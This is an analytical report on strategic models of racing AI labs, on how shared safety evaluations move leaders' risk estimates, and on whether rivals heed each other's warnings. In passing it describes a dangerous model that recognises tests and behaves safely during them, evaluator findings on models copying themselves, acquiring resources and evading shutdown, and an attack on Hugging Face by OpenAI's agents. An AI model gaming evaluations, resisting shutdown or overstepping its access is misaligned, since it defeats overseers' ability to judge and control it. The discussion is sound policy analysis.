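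Faster safety research makes pacing easier because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth. If safety research moved at three quarters of full speed, the limits in the table would fall to 2.5 and 5 per cent. Firms facing a hazard of 4 per cent could then pace, whereas before they could only race.

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Real companies develop models in private before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. If a firm secretly races for a year while its rival keeps its capabilities level with its safety research, the firm gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed work. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it cannot erase that lead.

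When the hazard is in the middle range, firms therefore keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. With the growth rates above and a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, the formula gives a maximum delay of about two years if the hazard is 6 per cent, one year if it is 5.5 per cent, and two and a half months if it is 5.1 per cent. Firms that only just prefer pacing need to see each other's work almost immediately. Below 5 per cent, the firms would rather race, so openness does not help.

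When the hazard is above 10 per cent, pacing can survive any delay. But joint racing is also possible at every delay, under the looser definition of a stable outcome that Fudenberg and Koh use for this part of the model. A high hazard therefore does not guarantee pacing when firms work in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

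### What if the firms put the hazard in different ranges?

Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same hazard, so applying their model to firms that disagree is an inference. Suppose each firm knows what the other believes, and the limits are again 5 and 10 per cent. If one firm puts the hazard at 9 per cent and the other at 6, both prefer pacing despite their disagreement, and they can keep it up as long as each expects the other to.

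If one firm puts the hazard at 6 per cent and the other at 4, both will race, even though their estimates are close. The second firm prefers racing to slowing down, and the first does better to race if its rival won't slow down. A small disagreement can therefore matter more than a large one if the two estimates fall on either side of the level at which a firm starts to prefer slowing down.

A firm that puts the hazard at 12 per cent would slow down even against a sceptic if it was ahead. If its lead was worth six months of full-speed work, it could keep pace with safety research for a year before the sceptic caught up. The sceptic would then overtake it and create the danger instead. Holding back would no longer make anyone safer, so the worried firm would join the race. A year's delay is still more than a worried firm could achieve in the basic two-firm game.

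Ending the disagreement would not be enough to prevent a race either. Two firms that agree the hazard is 4 per cent will race, and two that agree it is 7 per cent may also race if neither trusts the other to slow down. Agreement helps only if the firms' shared estimate of the hazard is high enough, and in the middle range they must also trust each other.

### How much would coordination save?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the gain from coordination. He models three labs that agree about the danger. The dangerous period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses, once and for all, what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety, and the rest is used to serve customers.

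A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its business, and one also wins a prize worth half of the industry's total value. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win the prize.

Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, finish the dangerous period in 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 per cent. He also tries a full-speed risk of 25 per cent.

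| | Risk at full speed 75% | Risk at full speed 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Gain from coordination | 69 points | 21 points |
| Share of computing power for capability research under the rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |

The 18 months are an assumption, because Gan adjusted the strength of the contest until racing labs chose that speed. He adjusted it again for the 25 per cent case. The common rule is also extreme, since under it labs spend less than 1 per cent of their computing power on capability research. A rule that could delay the finish by at most 12 months would lower the risk from 75 to 47 per cent. That result is probably a better guide to what a pact could achieve, if the danger is as great as the scenario assumes.

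To find out why the labs race, Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must lower the total hazard before a lab accepts it. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.25 per cent makes up for receiving the payoff a month later. A racing lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it needs a cut of 0.75 per cent to make up for the same wait. It needs a further 7.5 per cent to make up for its worse odds of winning the prize.

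If a lottery decided who won the prize, the labs would have no reason to hurry for it, and the risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. That is about 91 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. How much of the race incentives explain depends on whether one first removes the contest or each lab's neglect of the harm to others, because each makes the other worse. If the labs already counted the full hazard from their own research, ending the contest would account for only 39 per cent of the improvement. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent, and it falls to 44 per cent when the risk at full speed is 25 per cent.

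The labs in Gan's model always agree about the risk, but his figures suggest that disagreement would affect how fast they go. A lab that puts the risk at full speed at 75 per cent expects slowing down from that speed to lower the total hazard by 8.3 per cent for each month of delay, while a lab that puts it at 25 per cent expects a reduction of only 1.7 per cent. In the contest that Gan fitted to the 75 per cent case, a racing lab needs a reduction of about 8.3 per cent to justify each month of delay, so the more optimistic lab would want to go even faster.

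A lab could not achieve much by following the common rule alone. If one lab cut its capability research to 0.06 per cent of its computing power, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would fall to 57 per cent, and the improvement would be about a quarter of what all three could achieve together.

More spending on safety would not slow the race either. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs spend all of the remaining 75 per cent on capability research. The risk falls, but only to 54 per cent. He concludes that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

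### More rivals and repeated choices

In a 2026 working paper, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports their finding that each firm devotes a larger share to speed when it has more rivals, which makes the race faster and more dangerous. In Polborn's earlier model, firms did not divide a budget, and two rivals could be worse than many. Gan's main calculation agrees with the newer result that more rivals increase the danger, giving a risk of 53 per cent for two labs, 75 per cent for three and 81 per cent for four.

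Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find that firms may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. Dziuda gives an explanation similar to Tan's: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. A firm's leader can therefore sincerely warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on AI. Rules that bind the whole industry would relieve the pressure on each firm to cut corners.

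They are more hopeful than Tan about what one company can do. If it can convince its rivals that it will move slowly and invest in safety, they should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, however, when one lab holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business and speed up if it is small.

Limiting firms' access to computing power can backfire when there are few firms, because they may cut back on safety as well as speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government project that put safety first could also lead private firms to be more careful.

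Abraham and colleagues study rivals who can respond to each other repeatedly. In the single-round example from their RAND report, a country gained 2.4 by accelerating alone, so mutual caution was stable only if the shared harm exceeded 2.4.

In the repeated version, the countries choose again in every round until one of them succeeds. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. Suppose each round has a 10 per cent chance of success, and caution and acceleration bring the same income in the meantime. A country that accelerates first is ahead for only one round before its rival responds, so the advantage is worth a tenth as much, or 0.24. But both countries then accelerate until one succeeds, and both suffer the shared harm. Caution is therefore stable if the harm is greater than 0.24.

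A sceptical country that puts the harm at 1 would accelerate in the single-round game but hold back in the repeated game if it expected its rival to do the same. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same estimate of the harm, so applying their condition to each country separately is an inference. It suggests that rivals who can punish each other can cooperate with much less concern about the risk than rivals who cannot.

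The threat of punishment is a weaker deterrent near the end of the race. If the chance of success in each round rises to 50 per cent, breaking away is worth 1.2, and the sceptic accelerates. Abraham and colleagues also point out that punishment works only if countries can detect a breach. A rival that could accelerate unnoticed for several rounds would be more tempted to do so.

### Which assumptions decide the matter?

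In all these models, firms or countries can race even when they agree about the danger. Whether they can stop depends largely on the three features in the table.

| Model | What the loser gets | Does one side's restraint lower the risk? | Can rivals see and respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Nothing, in the main version | No | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Profits, but lower ones | Yes, if it is ahead | Yes, at once or after a delay |
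| Gan | Its existing business | Yes, partly | No, each lab chooses once |
| Abraham and colleagues | A smaller payoff than the winner's | Only if the other is cautious too | Only in the repeated version |

In Tan's formulas, the incentive to go first depends heavily on the loser's share. In his example, if the loser received about 42 per cent of the technology's value, the players would go first only when deployment was worthwhile for both together. With an equal split, neither would gain by going first. He therefore favours agreements that share the winner's profits. He also wants developers to put up a large deposit that they would lose if they deployed a system without a safety certificate. To make a developer take full account of the harm to both players, the deposit would have to be twice D, which no company could afford if D is a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still make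 going first less attractive.

The winner probably would not take everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider races between states and question whether the first to build general AI could dominate the rest. If it could not, the losers might catch up in time, and coming second would be much less frightening. Companies now sell competing AI models, which also looks unlike a race with a single winner. The winner could take everything, however, if it built a superintelligence that could stop anyone else from building another.

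Leaders can disagree about what winning or losing the race would bring as much as about the risk of catastrophe. A leader who expects the winner to take everything has a strong incentive to race, while one who expects a shared market does not, even if both face the same rivals. The claim that incentives matter more than beliefs is therefore only partly right, because many of a firm's incentives depend on what its leaders expect from winning or losing.

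Labs could reduce the reward for winning by sharing their technology. In Gan's model, labs that immediately published all their capability findings would slow to the same speed as under the common rule, because none of them could get ahead. Real labs, however, publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign competitors can read whatever they publish.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm determines how great the danger is, so a firm that is behind doesn't make the world safer by slowing down. The leader therefore has the strongest case for restraint without a pact, but only while it stays ahead. If a company doing safety research advances at half of full speed, a one-month lead lets it hold back for about two months before a rival at full speed catches up.

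Fudenberg and Koh argue that letting rivals see each other's progress helps because a firm can respond quickly when its rival breaks away. Tan agrees that monitoring can calm a race while everyone is far from the finish, but warns that a player that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system.

They disagree because Tan's race has a finish line, after which no firm can punish another. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep competing until a disaster stops them, so the threat of a future race remains effective. Among real companies, the strength of that threat will depend partly on when their leaders expect AI to become decisive. A leader who expects it in ten years has good reason to fear retaliation, while one who expects it next year may think a rival would respond too late. Two leaders who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore still fail to cooperate because they disagree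 about how soon the race will end.

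## Can shared evidence and evaluations narrow the gap?

If outside evaluators examined every frontier model and published their results, the heads of all the companies would have the same evidence. Their estimates of catastrophic risk might still not move closer together, because the effect of a result depends on what a leader believed beforehand and how she interprets it.

### How far does one result move a belief?

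Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, and it is simplest when written in odds. A leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent gives it odds of 1 to 3 (25 per cent against 75). To update, she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if catastrophe lies ahead divided by its probability if it does not.

Suppose one leader puts the probability of catastrophe at 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3, and another puts it at 1 per cent, or 1 to 99. A safety test then gives an alarming result with a likelihood ratio of 5. The first leader's odds rise to 5 to 3, or 62.5 per cent, and the second's rise to 5 to 99, or 4.8 per cent. Both trust the test and update correctly, but the gap between them grows from 24 percentage points to almost 58.

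The table shows how four starting points change after the same result, and after an equally strong reassuring result, which is five times more probable if no catastrophe will occur than if one will.

| Starting estimate | After the alarming result | After the reassuring result | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5% | 6.3% | Already above |
| 2% | 9.3% | 0.4% | 5.4 |
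| 1% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 11 |
| 0.12% | 0.6% | 0.02% | About 92 |

Cooperation depends less on the size of the gap than on whether the sceptic's probability of catastrophe ends up above her threshold. In the two-firm game, that threshold was 10 per cent when a catastrophe was nine times as bad as winning was good. The sceptical firm started at 2 per cent, so the alarming result would leave it just short. Two such results would take even a leader who started at 1 per cent to 20 per cent, because their ratios multiply to 25. The ratios can be multiplied this way only if the tests are independent. If both tests have the same flaw, the second adds little.

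For leaders who started at 25 and 1 per cent, the reassuring result narrows the gap from 24 points to 6. But it also lowers the worried leader's estimate below 10 per cent, so both firms are now tempted to build. If the test missed something, the leaders have moved closer to agreement because of an error.

### When an opinion is evidence

Robert Aumann proved a theorem about disagreement in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). As Bostrom and colleagues summarise it, rational people with the same priors must hold the same estimate once their estimates are common knowledge, even if they share none of their evidence. Estimates are common knowledge when each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows hers, and so on.

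Suppose two leaders each put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, and each then runs a private test. One gets an alarming result with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises her estimate to 25 per cent. The other gets a reassuring result, which lowers his to 2 per cent. When they compare estimates, each can work out how strong the other's result was. If the tests were independent, both leaders should combine the two results, which gives 5.8 per cent.

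Now suppose that neither ran a test, and that 25 and 2 per cent are just their starting estimates. Neither learns anything new about AI from hearing the other's number, and both can rationally keep their estimates. The theorem does not cover them, because they have different priors. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people in a dispute start from identical priors. They add that whatever makes it hard to share data can also make it hard to share honest estimates. A company that keeps an alarming result secret is unlikely to publish the conclusion it drew from that result.

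Exchanging estimates can still help leaders find out why they disagree. If their estimates converge, they probably disagreed because each knew something the other did not. If their estimates don't change even though they trust each other's honesty, they probably have different priors.

### Why more evidence may not help

Different priors would not matter for long if everyone agreed on how strongly each result counted as evidence. Three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of catastrophe, have a combined ratio of 125, which would raise even a leader's estimate of 0.12 per cent to above 10 per cent.

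*Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) drops the assumption that people know how the signals they see relate to the truth. In its model, two people see the same endless series of signals, but they are unsure how to interpret them and have different views about it. Even if both follow Bayes' rule, they may still disagree however many signals they see. In some cases, even slight uncertainty about how to interpret the signals is enough to keep them from agreeing.

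Shared evidence can widen a disagreement when people interpret it differently. For example, two leaders might both put the risk from a new model at 10 per cent before it passes ten safety tests in a row. Both think that a safe model would pass 90 per cent of such tests. The first thinks that a dangerous model would pass 50 per cent, while the second thinks that it would recognise the tests, behave safely during them and pass 99 per cent. After the ten passes, the first leader's estimate falls to 0.03 per cent and the second's rises to 22 per cent.

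A hundred more passed tests would widen the leaders' disagreement. The record shows how often this model passes, but not how often a dangerous model would. An evaluator could investigate this by training models to have hidden faults and counting how many the tests catch. The leaders might still disagree about whether planted faults resemble accidental ones.

People can dispute the results of real evaluations in either direction. A sceptic can dismiss alarming behaviour as an artefact of an unrealistic scenario, or of instructions that pushed the model towards bad behaviour. If the model does nothing alarming, a worried observer can say that the testers did not find the prompts or tools that would bring out a dangerous ability, or that the model knew it was being tested. These objections are sometimes correct. But someone who has an objection to every possible result is treating each one as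 having a likelihood ratio close to 1, so no number of tests will change her mind.

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people what they would conclude from various events, including a year of global economic growth above 15 per cent before 2070. Ten said that such growth would raise their estimate of the risk from AI, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some took it to mean that people had learned to control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of dangerous AI to come. Worried and sceptical participants were both divided.

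### Eight weeks of argument

The 22 people took part in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023.

Half of the participants were sceptics: nine superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events, and two experts in relevant fields. All eleven had earlier put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. The other half were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. The organisers began their search for this second group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

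An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Most of the company leaders seem to have had a much broader definition in mind when they spoke of catastrophe.

The median sceptic worked for 80 hours over the eight weeks, and the median worried participant worked for 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent in which the two tried to summarise each other's views. Sceptics also read a set of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind.

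By the end, the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics' median had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, but their mean had fallen from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent, so it is unclear whether they became more worried. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments: governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring.

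Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main reason the two sides disagreed. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked both sides for the best arguments on each side, the answers largely matched. Worried participants knew, for instance, that sceptics thought killing every human would be extremely hard and would require many things to go wrong in a short time. However, some participants complained that the others had misunderstood them, and people can list an argument without appreciating its strength.

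The two groups disagreed more about speed than about whether AI would ever become powerful. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted for making predictions.

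This result is fairly typical of adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a survey of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, found that they usually led to a deeper understanding of the problem but no clear winner. The survey covers only completed projects, so it probably overstates how well the method works.

### What would change their minds?

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to look for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. Together they came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives the median answers for five of them. Before considering any of these events, the median sceptic's estimate was 0.1 per cent and the median worried participant's was 25 per cent.

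| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Worried: chance of the event | Worried: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
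| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |

Of the events that could happen by 2030, each side's estimates would shift most if people like themselves changed their minds. The worried group would become much less worried if alignment researchers did, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said it would not affect their estimates at all. One said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they could not convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them later. Deferring to people whose judgement one trusts can be reasonable, since they may have noticed something new. But it also means that a respected colleague may do more than a test result to change a company leader's mind.

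The sceptics mostly wanted evidence from real-world events, such as an AI system swinging a democratic election on its own, or developers trying to destroy an expensive system because it had sought power. They also cared about progress in lethal technology, which bears on their doubt that anything could kill everyone. The worried group cared more about whether researchers were solving the alignment problem. More research on the question that matters most to one side would therefore often not change the other side's view.

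Evidence on some popular topics would not have narrowed the gap. Neither the median sceptic nor the median worried participant would have changed their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4 per cent a year, or if the US government required companies to test AI models before deploying them.

### The test both sides accepted

The question with the most potential to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR is an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. This question was the most unifying for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. The next best question was the most unifying for seven pairs.

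Even so, participants expected it to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2 per cent, and Yael put it at 22.9 per cent. If evaluators found the three abilities, Blake's estimate would barely change and Yael's would rise to 30.5 per cent, which would widen the gap. If evaluators did not find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4 per cent. Blake put the chance of finding them at 15 per cent and Yael put it at 31.5 per cent, which combine to about 22 per cent. Weighting the two outcomes by that chance gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the reduction is 5.35 per cent.

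Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from worried people becoming less worried when nothing bad turns up. In the two-firm game, that would not increase restraint, because the worried firm was already willing to hold back and the sceptical firm would still build.

The 5 per cent is also an average of what the participants themselves expected, and a sceptic cannot expect to change her mind much. Her present estimate has to equal the average of her possible future ones, so if she puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, she cannot consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that new evidence will raise her estimate to 1 per cent or higher. If the worried group is right about what evaluators will find, the sceptics will change their estimates more than they expect.

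A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 10. A leader whose estimate was 1 per cent would still build if her threshold were 10 per cent. But the study's definition covers only extinction and near-permanent collapse. If she thinks such an outcome would be 99 times as bad as winning would be good, her threshold is 1 per cent, and the finding would bring her estimate up to it. Several sceptics said that they already considered their own low estimates worrying. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity dies as they would to a 25 per cent chance, since both are far too high.

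The gap also shrinks if the question covers a wider range of disasters. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable before 2100. The median was 35 per cent for the worried group and 7.6 per cent for the sceptics, so they differed by a factor of about five instead of about two hundred. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.35 would move a sceptic from 7.6 to 10 per cent. The threshold for these disasters would probably be higher, though, because some are less bad than extinction. Before companies spend money on tests to settle a disagreement about "catastrophe", they should check how much of it comes from the definition.

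### Has the test been met?

The deadline for the METR question is 31 December 2030. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is relevant but does not answer the question by itself, because a positive answer requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models have all three abilities. It is unclear whether any evaluator has done so.

People could also disagree about how to apply the detailed criteria. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that one criterion is much harder to meet than the rest for frontier models, which run on specialised hardware. A human group would need a team of engineers to meet it. Someone who judges by the spirit of the question could consider it answered well before someone who insists on every criterion.

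Participants had already thought of reasons to give little weight to a positive finding from evaluators. A sceptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James listed several. The abilities might be very weak, the models might never use them outside a test, and the question could resolve positively without an AI harming anyone or improving itself. He also expected people to respond by strengthening their safeguards. Some worried participants said that they would be *less* worried, because evaluators good enough to discover such abilities by 2030 would be a welcome surprise. So even the question that participants chose to bring their views closer together is open to the kind of disagreement that Acemoglu and his colleagues describe.

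The project is more basically limited as a guide to AI companies because neither group represented their leaders. The organisers paid participants by the hour to examine why they disagreed, and kept them anonymous in the published report. A chief executive has shareholders, a public reputation and a large stake in the answer, and may know things about unreleased models that no superforecaster does. The median sceptic's 0.1 per cent is lower than any estimate the head of a frontier developer is known to have given, so a sceptical leader might need less evidence than these sceptics did. That leader would also have more to lose by admitting to being convinced.

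It is still unclear how to get people with power over AI to agree on its risks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for governments to build the means to halt AI development worldwide. Their list of about 400 questions that still need research includes how to create a common understanding of the risks.

### Who changes their mind after a talk?

Other audiences are easier to persuade. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. Audience questions followed.

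Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

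Most people did not change their answer. Newcomers to the subject were the most likely to do so, as the table shows.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, in their own view | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The evening may have changed people's views less than these figures suggest. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a conclusion may feel pressure to report agreement, even anonymously. They had no comparison group and did not ask the audience again weeks later, and one of them was the speaker. The audience had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and about half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the comparison.

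The pattern by familiarity is still plausible and would help explain why eight weeks of argument did so little in 2023. A good argument gives new evidence to someone hearing it for the first time, but someone who has heard it many times has already taken it into account. The heads of frontier developers have been hearing these arguments for a decade, so they probably resemble the bottom rows of the table more than the top one. A public event could influence them indirectly, by changing the minds of their employees, customers or governments.

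### Whose forecasts have been better?

Track records might settle the matter if arguments do not. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave participants incentives to share persuasive arguments and forecast accurately. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Extensive debate did little to bring the two groups together, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*.

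Nobody can check those forecasts before 2100, but some of the tournament's other questions were about the near future. The superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, five years earlier than the experts expected and ten years earlier than the superforecasters did.

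Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to a set of AI advances that later happened, while experts had given them 24.6 per cent. The page is a machine-written summary, so the exact figures need caution. If they are right, the experts' average was about 2.5 times as high, which favours their forecasts over the superforecasters' for these advances.

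That is weaker evidence about catastrophe than it may seem. A fair comparison also has to include advances that did not happen, because someone who predicted every conceivable advance would do very well on a list of those that did. The advances are also related, since one unexpectedly good method can produce several at once, so multiplying 2.5 by itself for each advance would greatly exaggerate the strength of the evidence. Most importantly, these forecasts were about what AI would be able to do. A superforecaster could admit she had underestimated the speed of progress and still think people would keep control of the results.

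Still, she should probably shift her view somewhat. The sceptics' expectation of slow progress was one of their main reasons for thinking catastrophe unlikely this century, and events have counted against it. The Forecasting Research Institute expects to learn more in 2030, when most of the questions from its adversarial collaboration will have answers. The institute leaves open how far a group that proves right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100.

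### Why disagreement can produce better evidence

People who disagree have a reason to look for evidence, because each expects it to prove them right. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik (2009) model a decision-maker who relies on an adviser with the same goals but a different opinion. The adviser works harder to find evidence than a like-minded one would, because he expects it will tend to move her toward his view. He also has a motive to hide evidence against that view. Che and Kartik find that the benefit to the decision-maker from his extra effort can outweigh the harm from what he hides.

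The same incentive would apply to two companies considering a joint test. Suppose the test raises the alarm 80 per cent of the time if catastrophe lies ahead and 16 per cent of the time if it does not. A worried leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent thinks there is a 32 per cent chance of an alarm. She expects the test to raise her sceptical rival's estimate of the risk from 2 to 3.3 per cent on average. The sceptic puts the chance of an alarm at only 17 per cent, and expects the test to lower the worried leader's estimate from 25 to about 17 per cent on average. Each should be willing to pay for the test because each expects it to bring the other's estimate closer to their own.

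Two companies that disagree about catastrophic risk cannot both be right, and the one whose view the test contradicts will want to suppress the result. Before the test, the companies would have to agree that the evaluator will publish whatever it finds, and on how much an alarm or a clean result should count. A leader who decides how much a result counts after seeing it can choose the answer that suits her. Rival companies share their goals less fully than the adviser and decision-maker in the model, so evidence that one company produces alone is harder to trust.

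### DuPont and the ozone layer

Companies have sometimes changed course after an independent scientific finding. In the 1980s the American company DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists had warned since 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the strength of the evidence for years, but it had promised to stop production if reputable research showed that CFCs endangered health.

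In early March 1988, DuPont's chief executive told a group of US senators that the science did not yet justify drastic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, more than 100 scientists organised by NASA, announced that ozone had already declined over the populated northern latitudes, and by more than existing models had predicted. Nine days later DuPont said it would phase out its CFC production.

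The timing suggests that the evidence mattered. The panel had reanalysed the satellite and ground-station data together, which made it hard to blame the decline on one faulty instrument. One of DuPont's own scientists had also taken part, so the result was much harder for the company to dismiss as an artefact than a study by its critics would have been.

DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs also has a commercial explanation. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it had been developing substitutes that it could sell at a higher price if everyone had to give up the old chemicals. Governments had already agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve the use of CFCs, so DuPont could expect its rivals to face limits as well. In terms of the two-firm game, the substitutes reduced what DuPont would gain by carrying on alone, so stopping made sense at a lower level of danger.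 The treaty made it more likely that the other producers would stop too.

The two explanations are compatible. DuPont had the same commercial interests at the beginning of March as at the end, so those interests do not explain the sudden change. Without them, though, the panel's report might have led only to another request for more research. Frontier developers are in a harder position on both evidence and commercial interests. The panel measured damage that had already happened, while a safety test on today's models supports only an inference about future ones. A developer that stopped after a bad result would also give up its main business, with no safer substitute ready to sell.

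## Do companies believe warnings that come from a competitor?

Evidence that an AI system is dangerous usually comes first from the company that built it. Its rivals cannot examine the system, and they know that the company would gain if they slowed down, so they may ignore a true warning. The best test so far of whether rivals act on such evidence is the industry's response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

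### Why a true warning can fail

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes two competing labs. Each has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its rival the system's evidence. In a race, a warning can look like manipulation, and a lab that suspects its rival of inflating the risk will not act on the rival's evidence.

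A firm might exaggerate a warning out of greed, because a rival that slows down is easier to beat, or out of sincere concern. In the earlier examples, firm A put the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent, while firm B put it at 2 per cent and would consider holding back only if its estimate rose above 10 per cent. If A gets an alarming test result with a likelihood ratio of 5, an honest report would raise B's estimate to 9.3 per cent, just short of the threshold. B's leader knows that A's leader will be tempted to make the result sound slightly worse than it was.

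That suspicion greatly weakens the warning. Suppose the test raises the alarm 80 per cent of the time if catastrophe lies ahead and 16 per cent of the time if it does not. If B thinks there is a one-in-four chance that A would report an alarm whatever the test found, A's report has a likelihood ratio of only 2.3 and raises B's estimate of the risk to 4.5 per cent. A better test would not help much, because B doubts A. Even a perfect test would raise the ratio only to 4. With a perfect test, B's estimate could reach 10 per cent only if B put the chance that A would report an alarm regardless of the result below about 18 per cent.

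According to the ICML paper, a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a warning seem more severe. Suppose A runs ten independent tests of this kind and publishes one alarming result. Even if there is no danger, the chance that at least one test raises a false alarm is 83 per cent. If B knows that A chose the result from ten, it should give the alarm a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. B will also wonder whether A selected the next result it publishes, even if A ran only one test that time.

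The other main result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. A system shows hysteresis when its behaviour depends on its past as well as on present conditions. In the model, labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a threshold of risk for taking action. Even compelling warnings then don't lead them to act together.

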